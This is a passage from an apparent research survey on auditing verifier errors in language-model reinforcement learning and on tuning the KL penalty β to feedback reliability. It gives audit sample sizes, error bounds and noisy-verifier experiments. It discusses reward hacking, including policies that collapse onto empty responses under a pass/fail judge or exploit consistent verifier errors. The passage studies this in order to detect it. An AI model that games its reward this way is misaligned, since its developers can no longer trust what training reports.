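The second row is stricter because each audit adds another chance of error. If the error share stayed near 5% and each audit had a 5% chance of wrongly loosening the limit, 20 independent audits would produce at least one such mistake 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the 20 audits keeps the total chance of a mistake at or below 5%, but an audit that finds no errors can then show only that the error share is at most 3.0%. The 20 audits take 4,000 labels in total.

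The sample should include only one response per prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. If errors among passing responses were that strongly correlated, auditing eight responses to each of 25 prompts would provide only as much information as about 42 independent labels, and finding no errors would put an upper bound of 6.8% on the share of passing responses that are wrong.

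Audits also have to be frequent. In another study in the same survey, five of ten runs against a pass/fail judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses, so an audit every 200 steps would have come too late. If one in 1,000 passing responses contains a hack, an audit of 200 passing responses would miss it about 82% of the time, so developers should also audit whenever the pass rate or the style of the responses changes suddenly.

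Checking only the responses that pass misses false rejections, which are correct responses that the verifier rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. To find out whether false rejections are holding back learning on hard problems, developers would need to check a separate sample of rejected responses, grouped by problem difficulty.

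The error rate an audit reports depends on what the audit counts and how accurate it is. Zhang cites an audit of two coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong program. This figure is not the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, because that share depends on how often the policy writes such programs. Zhang's stricter tests had faults of their own, and using them as the audit would have roughly doubled the apparent error share.

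Even a flawless audit covers only the errors in the feedback, so a clean result justifies lowering only the part of β that protects against those errors.

### Varying the error rate and β together

The most direct way to test whether the limit should depend on reliability is to vary both β and the error rate of the feedback, then score the resulting policies with a trusted check. A brief search found no experiment that does this for a verifier.

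*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) varied only the verifier's errors, adding random ones during training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measuring the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks. With GRPO, accepting wrong responses lowered accuracy more than rejecting correct ones at the same rate. Accuracy was 48.4% with the clean verifier, 47.8% when the verifier rejected 10% of correct responses, and 46.8% when the verifier accepted 10% of wrong ones.

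Other studies vary only β. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) based rewards on the policy's own confidence, without checking the answers, and compared β = 0 with β = 0.005. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty slowed both the growth of overconfidence and the loss of variety.

Ackermann and colleagues came closest to the full test. In their mathematics runs, a KL penalty helped when the feedback came from a judge and hurt when it came from an answer matcher. But they used only one value of β, and the judge and the matcher differ in both the number and the kind of errors they make.

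A fuller experiment would take a task with an exact check, add random errors in some runs and consistent errors in others, each at several rates, and test several values of β for each combination. The earlier calculation implies that the best β should fall as random errors increase. With consistent errors, the best β should depend on how often the reference model already writes the responses that exploit them, so two checks with the same error rate could need quite different limits.
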